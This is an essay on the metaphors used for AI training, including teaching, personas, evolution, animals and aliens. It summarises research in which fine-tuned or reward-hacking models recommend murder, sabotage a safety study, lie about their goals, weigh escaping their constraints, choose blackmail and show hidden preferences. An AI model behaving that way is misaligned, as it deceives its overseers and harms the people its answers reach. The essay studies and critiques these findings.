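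Some words are also useful for one question and misleading for another. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy write in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, the rules that assign rewards, rarely express human goals accurately. Turner objects to treating a reward function as a statement of goals, because its role is to change the network. But developers choose a reward function to get certain results, so it makes sense to ask whether it gives those results high scores. It would be a mistake to assume that the trained model has adopted the reward function as its own goal.

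#### When talk of goals is justified

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a more permissive view of words such as "want" and "believe". In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can calculate from its physical make-up, assume that it will work as its designer intended, or treat it as a rational agent. In the last case, we work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will do what serves those wants. Dennett calls this the intentional stance and thinks that its success in predicting behaviour justifies it.

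Describing a system as having goals is useful only if it predicts something that simpler descriptions miss. Daniel Dennett's standard example is a chess program. Nobody can predict its next move by following the electric currents in the computer, and few people could do it by reading the code. But someone who knows the rules and assumes that the program wants to win can often predict the move easily, particularly when there is only one good move. We could also say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this tells us nothing new about lecterns.

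By this standard, it is reasonable to say that some AI agents want to pass their tests. When an agent finds one route blocked, tries another and then looks for a weakness in the scoring, its behaviour is easier to predict from the outcome it keeps working towards than from a list of its habits. McDermott's objection applies less here than it did to UNDERSTAND, because he was criticising names that researchers gave to code before it had done anything, while these descriptions come from watching what the agents do.

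A description of an agent's goal that has predicted its behavior well may stop doing so in new conditions. For example, a video-game agent seemed to want a coin until researchers moved the coin and the agent kept running to the right. Similarly, "it wants reward", "it wants to please the grader" and "it wants the tests to pass" lead to the same predictions as long as the same behavior achieves all three. To choose between these descriptions, researchers have to create conditions in which the goals require different behavior, for example by telling an agent that the tests are faulty and that nobody will count the score. If the agent then follows the written instructions rather than making the tests pass, passing the tests was not its overriding goal.

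## Training as teaching

Many people describe training an AI system as teaching. The comparison predicts some results of training well and others badly. Language models that picked up one bad programming habit in training have started recommending things like murder, which nobody would expect of a pupil. The comparison does better in predicting that a model, like a child, can learn a different lesson from the same behaviour if somebody has asked for it.

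Journalists used the word "teach" in January 2026, when Anthropic published a new constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) has a caption about a constitution that "teaches its chatbot how to think", and Axios published *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) the same day. Anthropic's own researchers also use the word.

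### What the word invites people to infer

Four inferences come easily to anyone who thinks of training as teaching.

| Inference from teaching | What training does |
|---|---|
| The lesson learned is the lesson intended | It makes the answers in the examples more likely, and many different changes to the network would do that |
| A narrow lesson stays narrow | It adjusts numbers that the model also uses for other subjects |
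| The learner grasps the reasons | It can use a reason only if the reason affects the training text or the scores, and the model may learn to repeat the reason without acting on it |
| Good behaviour shows good character | It scores what the model produces, and different internal causes can produce the same thing |

Pupils, like models, can memorise answers they don't understand, and some behave well only while an adult is watching. Someone who reasons "they taught it to be honest, so it is honest" is therefore relying on an idealised view of teaching. But teachers have long experience of how children misunderstand a lesson, while developers have only a few years' experience of how models do, and some of the results have surprised them.

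### Insecure code and murderous advice

The second inference failed in an experiment that Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for ordinary code, such as a function that copies a file, and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

After GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code, its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that its answers included a claim that AIs should rule the world and, when a user complained about her husband, a suggestion to bake him muffins with antifreeze. The trained model gave clearly misaligned answers to a selection of questions 20 per cent of the time, and to a larger set 5.9 per cent of the time.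 The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Models trained on only 500 different examples showed little of it, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

Two controls helped to identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The misalignment therefore depended on the combination of the insecure code and the request, not on the code alone.

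*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that fine-tuning merely undid OpenAI's controls and returned GPT-4o to something closer to the original text predictor. If the loss of these controls were the whole explanation, models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests should have behaved much the same. Betley and colleagues tested such models and found that they gave malicious answers to innocent questions, such as "What's your wish?", far less often than the models trained on insecure code.

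The control with the class was less reassuring than it looked. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training examples, with a remark about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The effect depended on the model, as GPT-4o reached only 0.3 per cent under the same wording.

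Mixing in good examples also hid the problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of them for fish dishes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip instead. A developer who asked only the ordinary questions would have concluded that the model was fine, which is the fourth inference in the table.

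### Cheating that spread

Those models learned from finished examples. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported a similar spread after reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored attempts. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reports that the model then sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues, and lied about its goals.

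In one test the model worked as a customer service agent and found a hidden message from a hacking group, which offered to free it from its restrictions if it installed a backdoor. It refused, but in its written reasoning it weighed the missed chance to escape its safety constraints against the risk of getting caught, so the refusal is poor evidence of good character. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

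These results count against the idea that a pupil who learns to exploit badly written tests learns only about tests. Sabotaging a safety study earned the model no points, so the results don't settle whether it wanted reward, which is the question the word "reward" raises.

The same study found that when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly did not develop the other misbehaviour. Strict instructions not to cheat made the misbehaviour worse, according to the headline of The Decoder's report. One explanation is that when a model cheats despite such an instruction and scores well, training also reinforces disobedience.

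Outside researchers have had mixed success repeating this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating. They averaged ten measures of misalignment into one score between 0 and 1. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the training run, while those told that cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. However, a team at the UK AI Security Institute, working with other models, found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable.

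### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

The remedy is called inoculation prompting, itself a metaphor taken from vaccination. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it with a harmless case in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematical questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned to do both. They then repeated the training with a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) reading "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals.

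The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of each training example of insecure code. The resulting model still wrote insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The meaning of the instruction mattered. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in code worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention them failed.

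Their explanation is that an instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. A small example shows how. Let w be a model's general tendency to answer in Spanish, and let an instruction to speak Spanish add c to it:

P(Spanish) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w + c × s)))

Here s is 1 if the instruction is present and 0 if it is not. Training on a Spanish answer raises w in proportion to 1 − P, the part of the probability that is still missing. With w = −4 and c = 8, the first update looks like this:

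| | P(Spanish) before the update | Push on w |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| With the instruction | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The same answer shifts the general tendency about 55 times as far when nobody has asked for Spanish. This calculation does not require the model to understand that an instruction excuses anything.

### Would a child learn the same lesson?

Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares inoculation prompting to a school play. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully learns to act, even though the two may say and do much the same things.

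The experiments support one inference from the teaching metaphor, that identical answers can produce different models. Someone who pictured training as copying a file would wrongly predict identical models. But the experiments refute another inference people draw from the teaching metaphor, that a lesson about code will affect only a model's coding.

The resemblance has limits, though. Telling GPT-4.1 before each training example that it was malicious and evil helped keep it honest, but few teachers would try this with a pupil, and there is no reason to think it would help. Tan and colleagues also found that training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, produced some emergent misalignment, whereas a teacher wouldn't worry much about a child who liked odd music.

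After training, an instruction can trigger the behaviour it forbids, which isn't how a child responds to being told not to play the bully. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when a question used the same unusual format as the 90 examples. They then trained models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never called themselves Hitler when no instruction was present. They did so in nearly all answers when given the training instruction, and in a substantial share when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

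Marks and colleagues also offered their comparison after the experiments it explains. It is easy to find a classroom story that fits a known result. To predict a new result, we would need to know beforehand which features of a classroom carry over to training, and the case of the forbidden character suggests that we often don't know this.

### Characters learned from human text

The persona selection model is a proposed explanation of why comparing language models with people works as well as it does. A language model learns to predict writing that is full of people, real and invented. It can continue a story about a jealous colleague more accurately if it represents what a jealous colleague would do. According to Marks and colleagues, the language model therefore learns to simulate many characters, or personas. In their account, later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant,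 and this character largely explains how a chatbot behaves.

On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. In the language of probability,

P(character | answer, request) ∝ P(answer | character, request) × P(character)

Suppose there are only two possible characters, a decent assistant with a starting probability of 99 per cent and a malicious one with 1 per cent. When a user asks for ordinary code, the decent assistant inserts a hidden flaw 2 per cent of the time and the malicious one 80 per cent of the time. The probability of the malicious character rises to about 29 per cent after one flawed answer and about 94 per cent after two. If the user has asked for flawed code, both characters supply it equally often, so the probability stays at 1 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern matches Betley's main experiment and the control.

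This also explains why the results look irregular when training is compared to teaching. They depend on which characters in human text tend to write such things, and villains may be more closely associated with sabotage, strange numbers or perverse tastes than any real pupil would be.

#### Evidence from inside the models

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for these characters inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they compared the model's internal activity before and after it became misaligned. Some patterns had grown stronger, including one that was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning this pattern up made the model misbehave, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour.

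Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar work on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. By adjusting single features, they raised the misalignment of well-behaved models to as much as 62 per cent and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. These interventions are much better evidence than a resemblance between the model's answers and a villain's lines, because changing the feature changed the behaviour. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

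But they don't show that the feature is a character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a rival account without a persona, in which ideas that often occur together in text end up close together inside the network, so an update aimed at one also affects its neighbours. A feature for villainy would naturally be close to sabotage on either account. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow training erodes earlier safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that the persona explanations depend on subjective choices about how to define and manipulate internal features.

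#### How much a character explains

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona model does not predict how coherent the new character will be. The observed characters are not very coherent. Betley's model gave ordinary answers most of the time, and Dubiński's behaved differently when a road trip became a fishing trip. Defenders of the persona model can say that a language model learns several characters and that cues select among them. That may be right, but the account rules out fewer results as it allows more characters and cues.

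Marks and colleagues face a similar difficulty with awkward cases. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then yes, and apologised, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent character and failing, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and unhuman behaviour counts as a bad performance, the theory needs an independent test of when a performance has failed.

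Marks and colleagues are uncertain whether anything in the system besides the Assistant has aims of its own. The views they describe range from the network being a neutral simulator, with any goals belonging to the character, to its being an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. They found traces of the Assistant's preferences in text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. When a user's message described a coin toss that would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred and one it did not, the model completed the user's sentence with the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and with the other result 1 per cent. Before its later training, the network showed no such leaning. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more reinforcement learning could produce abilities and aims that no character in the original text had.

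The theory also makes it harder to dismiss the anthropomorphic story in which AI systems resent working without pay. Marks and colleagues argue for a version of it in which, if the network represents the Assistant as human-like and mistreated, it may predict resentful behaviour and so produce it, whether or not anything in the system feels resentment. That is a reason to test for such behaviour, though they offer no case in which it has led to sabotage.

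### Reasons as well as rules

Explaining a rule to a pupil can help because she may apply the reason to a case the rule doesn't mention, whereas a comment explaining a line of ordinary code has no effect on what the program does. Anthropic's new constitution relies on Claude being more like the pupil. The earlier version was mostly a list of principles, while the new one gives reasons as well as rules. Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) as an account of its intentions for Claude's values and behaviour that has a crucial role in training. Amanda Askell told Axios that the company had previously called it a "soul" document and dropped the name partly because some people found it too suggestive of a sentient robot.

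In literal terms, developers can use the document to write and select training text. Experiments can test whether the reasons in that text help, and Anthropic has run some. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used simulated dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took one of these actions 22 per cent of the time.

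The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong, but this lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions encouraging the assistant to discuss its ethical obligations, and removed those instructions before training. In the new answers, the assistant still refused to misbehave but usually explained why. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and the pattern held when every set contained the same number of examples.

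In another set, a user faces an ethical problem and the assistant gives advice based on the constitution, so the assistant never faces the temptation itself. With 3 million tokens of this advice, Kutasov and colleagues reached a rate of about 1 per cent, matching the result from 85 million tokens of the dilemmas. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 per cent.

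This is good evidence that text containing reasons can generalise better than text showing only correct behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the reasons themselves made the difference, since the answers changed in other ways too. In one published example, the assistant that gives reasons also proposes to record the problem and raise it through proper channels, which is useful to learn in itself. A reason can also help without the model understanding it. An answer that mentions deception and oversight connects one dilemma with many others, so training on it may affect behaviour in more situations.

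One finding is easier to explain if training is seen as arithmetic rather than teaching. Kutasov and colleagues report that it also helps to put an instruction to "stop at nothing" in front of well-behaved answers. A teacher who said this would confuse the pupil. But in training, the instruction has the reverse effect of inoculation prompting: it makes good behaviour more surprising, so each good answer changes the model more.

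#### A model that can defend the lesson

Jose and Stastny tested the third inference more severely. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on roughly 56,000 documents they had written, which explained that cheating on tests is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find faults. The model had learned this idea by every ordinary check. It stated the idea, applied it to related questions, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating more leniently.

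They then trained it to cheat, and its misalignment scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. If it had absorbed the documents' lesson as a pupil might, cheating should have implied nothing bad about it, just as it implies nothing bad when an instruction permits it. Jose and Stastny had more success teaching a link the model did not already have. After reading that cheating models judge actions by their consequences, and then learning to cheat, it judged actions that way more often. They suspect that a few hundred million tokens can add an association but can't easily override one that pretraining has established.

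This result comes from one model, and larger training runs might do better. Still, it shows that a model's ability to explain and defend a principle is poor evidence about how later training will affect the model, though a teacher would reasonably expect more from a pupil who argued so well.

Good behaviour on a familiar test is also limited evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling its blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

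### Do models learn from what people write about AI?

A comparison normally has no effect on the thing it describes. Atoms did not change when physicists likened them to solar systems. Language models are an exception because developers train them on text that includes descriptions of AI. Training a model on a false comparison might help make the comparison true.

Individual answers show signs of this. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a passage about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips. The goal comes from stories about AI takeover, especially Bostrom's thought experiment. But the researchers had already written that there was a secret goal, and the model only filled in what it was, so this isn't evidence that Claude wants to make paperclips.

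Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. Each model then chose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. In one, it could build a successor loyal to its developers or one loyal to itself. Some scenarios resembled the documents added to the training text, and others came from textbooks that those documents did not cover.

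| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios like the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to subjects the documents had not covered. The effect of adding bad examples was small and did not carry over, perhaps because the ordinary text already contained many of them. The rate fell after removal, but alarming stories may not have been the cause, since the filter removed most discussion of AI, alarming or not.

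All four models were then trained further in the same way to make them helpful and safe. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the usual text chose badly 34 per cent of the time, and the one trained with extra good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. The model trained with extra bad examples also ended up better than the one trained on the usual text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that malign descriptions make the finished assistant more malign. The main experiment showed the opposite, although Tice and colleagues say that other ways of adding such text had a lasting effect.

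Results from larger models differ on how long the benefits last. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AIs, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. They think the models had learned from science fiction to expect AIs to behave badly, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a different name. By contrast, Jose and Stastny report that researchers at OpenAI found the effects of such documents often disappeared after further training and did not extend to more realistic tests.

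The evidence does not support asking people to stop writing about dangerous AI, because removing such writing helped less than adding good examples, which developers can do themselves. It is also only weak evidence about metaphor in particular. The added documents described what AIs did and why, and no one has yet trained otherwise identical models on texts that differ only in whether they call AI a genie, a tool or a pupil.

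## Evolution, animals and aliens as comparisons for AI

Natural selection favours reproductive success, but it has produced creatures that want other things. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from this that training will give AI systems goals that nobody intended. People hardly notice the metaphor in a word like "reward", but the comparison with evolution is an explicit argument, so critics can examine each step. They have found large differences between natural selection and training. The analogy shows that unintended goals are possible, but not how likely they are. Comparisons with animals and aliens establish even less, because people can pick a creature that behaves as they already expect AI to.

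### The argument from evolution

Natural selection makes genes more common if they help their carriers reproduce. The relevant measure, inclusive genetic fitness, counts an organism's own offspring and, with less weight, the extra offspring it helps its relatives have. Natural selection produced humans, yet they use contraception. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagined creatures that cared only about fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up sweets if sweets made them less likely to have descendants.

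The analogy pairs the parts as follows.

| Evolution | AI |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training, usually by gradient descent |
| Genetic fitness | The score or error that training measures |
| Humans | The trained model |
| Life as a hunter-gatherer | The training tasks |
| Contraception | A new way for the model to get what it wants without doing what the score measured |

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why selection for fitness did not produce a desire for fitness. A squirrel that hid nuts in order to have descendants would have to understand how winter, hunger and mating are connected. A squirrel with a simple urge to hide nuts survives the winter without understanding any of this, so mutation and selection produced the urge first. Similarly, genes could link the taste of sugar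 to pleasure in humans much more easily than they could build in a concept of nutrition. Sweetness usually accompanied nutrition, so it was a good proxy for it until people invented junk food.

They argue that gradient descent also tends to build whatever most easily improves the score. They suggest this is why some chatbots have flattered users even when the flattery fed their delusions. Training often rewarded flattery, so the models acquired something like an urge to flatter instead of concern for the user's welfare. A superintelligent AI might have many such urges, and ways of satisfying them that have nothing to do with people.

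How much of their case rests on evolution is disputed. They make the strong claim that humans developing AI play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer, but they also describe squirrel-like urges as only one example of how things could go wrong. One sympathetic reader takes the analogy to support just the first step of the book's argument, that the relation between training and preferences is complicated. The argument also depends heavily on the premises that developers will struggle to find and fix the complications, and that some will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built other AIs. Those premises need their own evidence, which the examples of squirrels and taste buds do not provide.

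Soares drew a similar distinction in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). His modest claim is that people regularly give up some fitness for other things, and his stronger claim is that the future would not be very good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that ours include fitness.

Some critics question even the modest claim. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) points out that most people want there to be future people like themselves, and that industrial civilisation made the population explode. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* discusses the book's example of sucralose, a sweetener that people enjoy although it doesn't feed them. It argues that sucralose brings people's behaviour closer to what natural selection favours, because overeating sugar was making them obese and less fertile. These are fair points about particular examples,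 but many people choose to have no children or fewer than they could raise, which is all the modest claim requires.

### How natural selection differs from training

Natural selection can alter a brain only through the genes that build it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that the genome contains far less information than the brain, and nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers in the network that produces the behaviour. They conclude that training should control behaviour much more precisely than selection does. They think human learning is a closer comparison, because someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, and were answering critics who say that the company's work will destroy the world.

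The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had already proposed a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, learning during life corresponds to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained system. Engineers take the place of evolution. Byrnes expects very difficult problems in giving AI the right goals, whichever comparison is right.

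Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the contraception example is also flawed because each human brain starts learning afresh in the world it is born into. A hunter-gatherer and a city dweller are therefore the results of two separate training runs, and the difference between them doesn't show how one trained system behaves in a new environment. The example would closely resemble the AI case if a brain that had learned everything among hunter-gatherers were then moved to a modern city.

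People do sometimes meet a new option as adults, after their brains have done much of their learning. Many women who grew up before the contraceptive pill, for example, began taking it in the 1960s. But brains learn from pleasure, pain and failed predictions, and nothing in these women's lives had trained them to maximise fitness, so in choosing the pill they were not abandoning what their brains' own training had rewarded.

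Pope's main target is a second use of the analogy. Human abilities grew very suddenly by evolutionary standards, and some people expect AI abilities to leap ahead in the same way, leaving behind the methods that kept earlier systems safe. Pope explains the human leap by what happened to learning when people died. If a brain makes two updates a second, then over a generation of 20 years it makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

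Natural selection takes one step per generation, while an animal's brain takes about a billion steps of learning in its lifetime. In most animals, everything learned is lost at death. Once human culture could pass on even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge accumulated roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic change, assuming that one learning step contributes at least as much as one step of selection. AI developers don't run a billion steps of learning, delete the result and then adjust the code slightly, so they can't get a comparable speedup by starting to keep what was learned. Pope accepts that progress could still accelerate sharply, for instance if AI systems do AI research, but thinks we should study that process directly.

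The philosopher William MacAskill adds that developers, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead. They can test a model in a wide range of situations, including ones designed to trick it, examine its internal activity, and train away a desire for power, which natural selection often favors.

#### Tigers, pugs and dogs that speak English

Defenders of the analogy reply that developers can correct only what they notice. A member of MIRI's staff gives the example of tigers, which can be bright orange and still catch deer because deer have trouble telling orange from green. The deer's eyesight puts selection pressure on some features of the tiger's coat, but not on whether it is orange or green. Training may likewise leave a model with traits that no test measures, and these could become important later.

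*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing gradient descent to breeding, where people do the selecting, rather than to natural selection. Paul Christiano, who has also preferred this comparison, thinks that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, but that the method might fail at abilities far beyond ours. The MIRI staff member replied that pugs can't breathe properly, even though breeders got the pugs they wanted.

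But gradient descent also gives developers much more control than breeding does. They can specify the output they want for billions of inputs, whereas, as one critic remarked, nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. The same critic pointed out that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, so a strange goal isn't necessarily likely just because countless strange goals would pass the tests. How likely it is depends on whether the simplest goal that passes is the one the developers intended, and we can't determine that by comparing AI to tigers or pugs.

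### What survives of the analogy

Pope argues that if we understand why something happened in evolution, and the cause is absent from AI development, then evolution is no evidence about AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope's principle seems logically sound to me, but the cause is absent only in some cases. AI training has no obvious counterpart to culture's sudden release of stored learning, though it does have one to the problem with proxies.

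Evolution and AI training both select behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. For example, a squirrel might store nuts because it has an urge to or because it is planning for winter, and it would have food in winter either way.

AI researchers have observed this directly, for example in the video-game agent that ran to the right instead of to the coin, so the argument does not depend on evolution. A model may acquire an aim that earned a good score in training but leads to different results when the model's options change. Unintended goals are therefore possible, but it does not follow that they are almost certain or that they would be disastrous.

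The evolution analogy works as an existence proof, because humans show that a process selecting for X doesn't always produce agents that want X. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the analogy only for this purpose. It compares relying on the analogy further to estimating the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war from the fact that most wars have fewer than a million. That fact is a reasonable guide before a war starts, but once the war is underway, even poor reports from it are better evidence. Evolution may have been among the best evidence available in 2005, but researchers can now train models and see which goals they seem to acquire. The results so far depend heavily on the details of training.

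### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) accuses people who worry about AI of choosing their comparisons selectively. He cites an interview in which Cotra likened training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult, however well you raise it. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He also asks why people compare training to evolution when they could compare it to what humans learn during their lives.

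Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee illustrates a possibility, but objects that listeners take it as a sign of what is likely. To use animals as evidence of likelihood, someone would have to collect all the relevant cases, not just the frightening ones, and count how often the animal turned on its owner. Even then, we would not know which of these animals an AI resembles.

Retrievers are gentle largely because people bred them for it over many generations, while a chimpanzee in a human home has had only an unusual upbringing. The comparison raises the question of whether training changes an AI system's basic tendencies or only its outward behaviour. Gradient descent can change any number in the network, which suggests that training is more like breeding. However, after further training, the model that learned to cheat in Anthropic's experiment behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved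 when programming.

Chris Leong, replying to Barnett, defended the chimpanzee comparison as a correction for people who think of AI as a child and assume that kind treatment will make it moral. He also noted that the interviewer had raised the competing comparison of AI to a tool. David Manheim applied the same criticism to Barnett's own forecast, in which AI systems fit into society and share many of our concepts. Barnett called this forecast a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim answered that it too rested on informal reasoning, and was perhaps only "reasoning by analogy with extra steps".

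Both sides of the debate over AI risk choose comparisons that suit their conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that it makes little difference whether AI abilities grow quickly or slowly, because enslaved dragons would roast their captors once they matured, however long that took. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons mature. But they compare suspicion of a friendly AI to suspecting that a colleague's home-made cookies are poisoned. We trust the colleague because people have eaten one another's baking for centuries and very few have died of it, but we have no such record for AI systems more capable than ourselves.

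Another reader thought Barnett was criticising the wrong thing. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody objects that fields aren't made of string, because the comparison is used to make one specific point about waves. On this view, a critic should ask what point an analogy is used to make and whether that point holds, rather than accept or reject all comparisons to chimpanzees. Barnett replied that people apply even this standard unevenly. In his experience, readers of the forum LessWrong object more when he compares AI to domesticated animals than when others compare it to aliens, which nobody has ever met. His complaint about the readers is fair, but our familiarity with domesticated animals doesn't necessarily mean that AI resembles them more.

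### Aliens and shoggoths

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that building superior AI is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. Some defenders say the comparison only expresses ignorance, since aliens might be friendly, hostile or indifferent. Barnett answers that the word "alien" also makes him picture beings that share no history with us, lack our concepts and pursue some goal relentlessly. The first two traits are poor descriptions of language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

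Real aliens might also be dangerous because of how they evolved, a reason that doesn't automatically apply to AI. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that intelligent aliens would almost certainly have originated in natural selection, a ruthlessly competitive process, and might therefore share our selfishness and hunger for power. AI systems don't inherit that history, but Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks they may acquire similar traits because competition between companies and between armies already subjects them to natural selection. This is a literal claim about which systems survive and spread, so its truth depends on what companies and armies select for. If a company kept only obedient systems, the process would be closer to dog breeding than to natural selection in the wild.

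The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery and a chatbot's praise of Hitler as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human. They are right about the behaviour itself, and the finding that misaligned models activate features connected with human villains supports them. But human-like motives can still be dangerous, as Hitler's were. Some of the causes are also unlike anything in people, since models have started recommending murder after being trained to write insecure code, and no human does that after practising it.

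The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a more general case in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023). He regards modern AI as a fundamentally new kind of thing, and distrusts articles that claim it is just like something else, whether they conclude that it is nothing new or that it will lead to disaster. He does not reject all metaphors, and finds human learning a better one for training neural networks than statistics. But he notes that this metaphor also suggests networks should learn best when they progress from easy lessons to hard ones, and he had yet to see a convincing demonstration of that.

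Barak has two objections to thinking of AI as a new species. Some future AI may well resemble an individual creature with its own goals, but this doesn't mean that most powerful AIs will. The comparison also encourages people to rank minds by size. Human brains are about three times as big as chimpanzees' brains, so an AI with a "brain" three times as big as ours might seem bound to dominate us as we dominate chimpanzees. Barak answers that intelligence consists of many skills, which improved together in our ancestors but need not do so in AI. The model that wins Olympiad medals but misreads clocks is an example of this uneven improvement.

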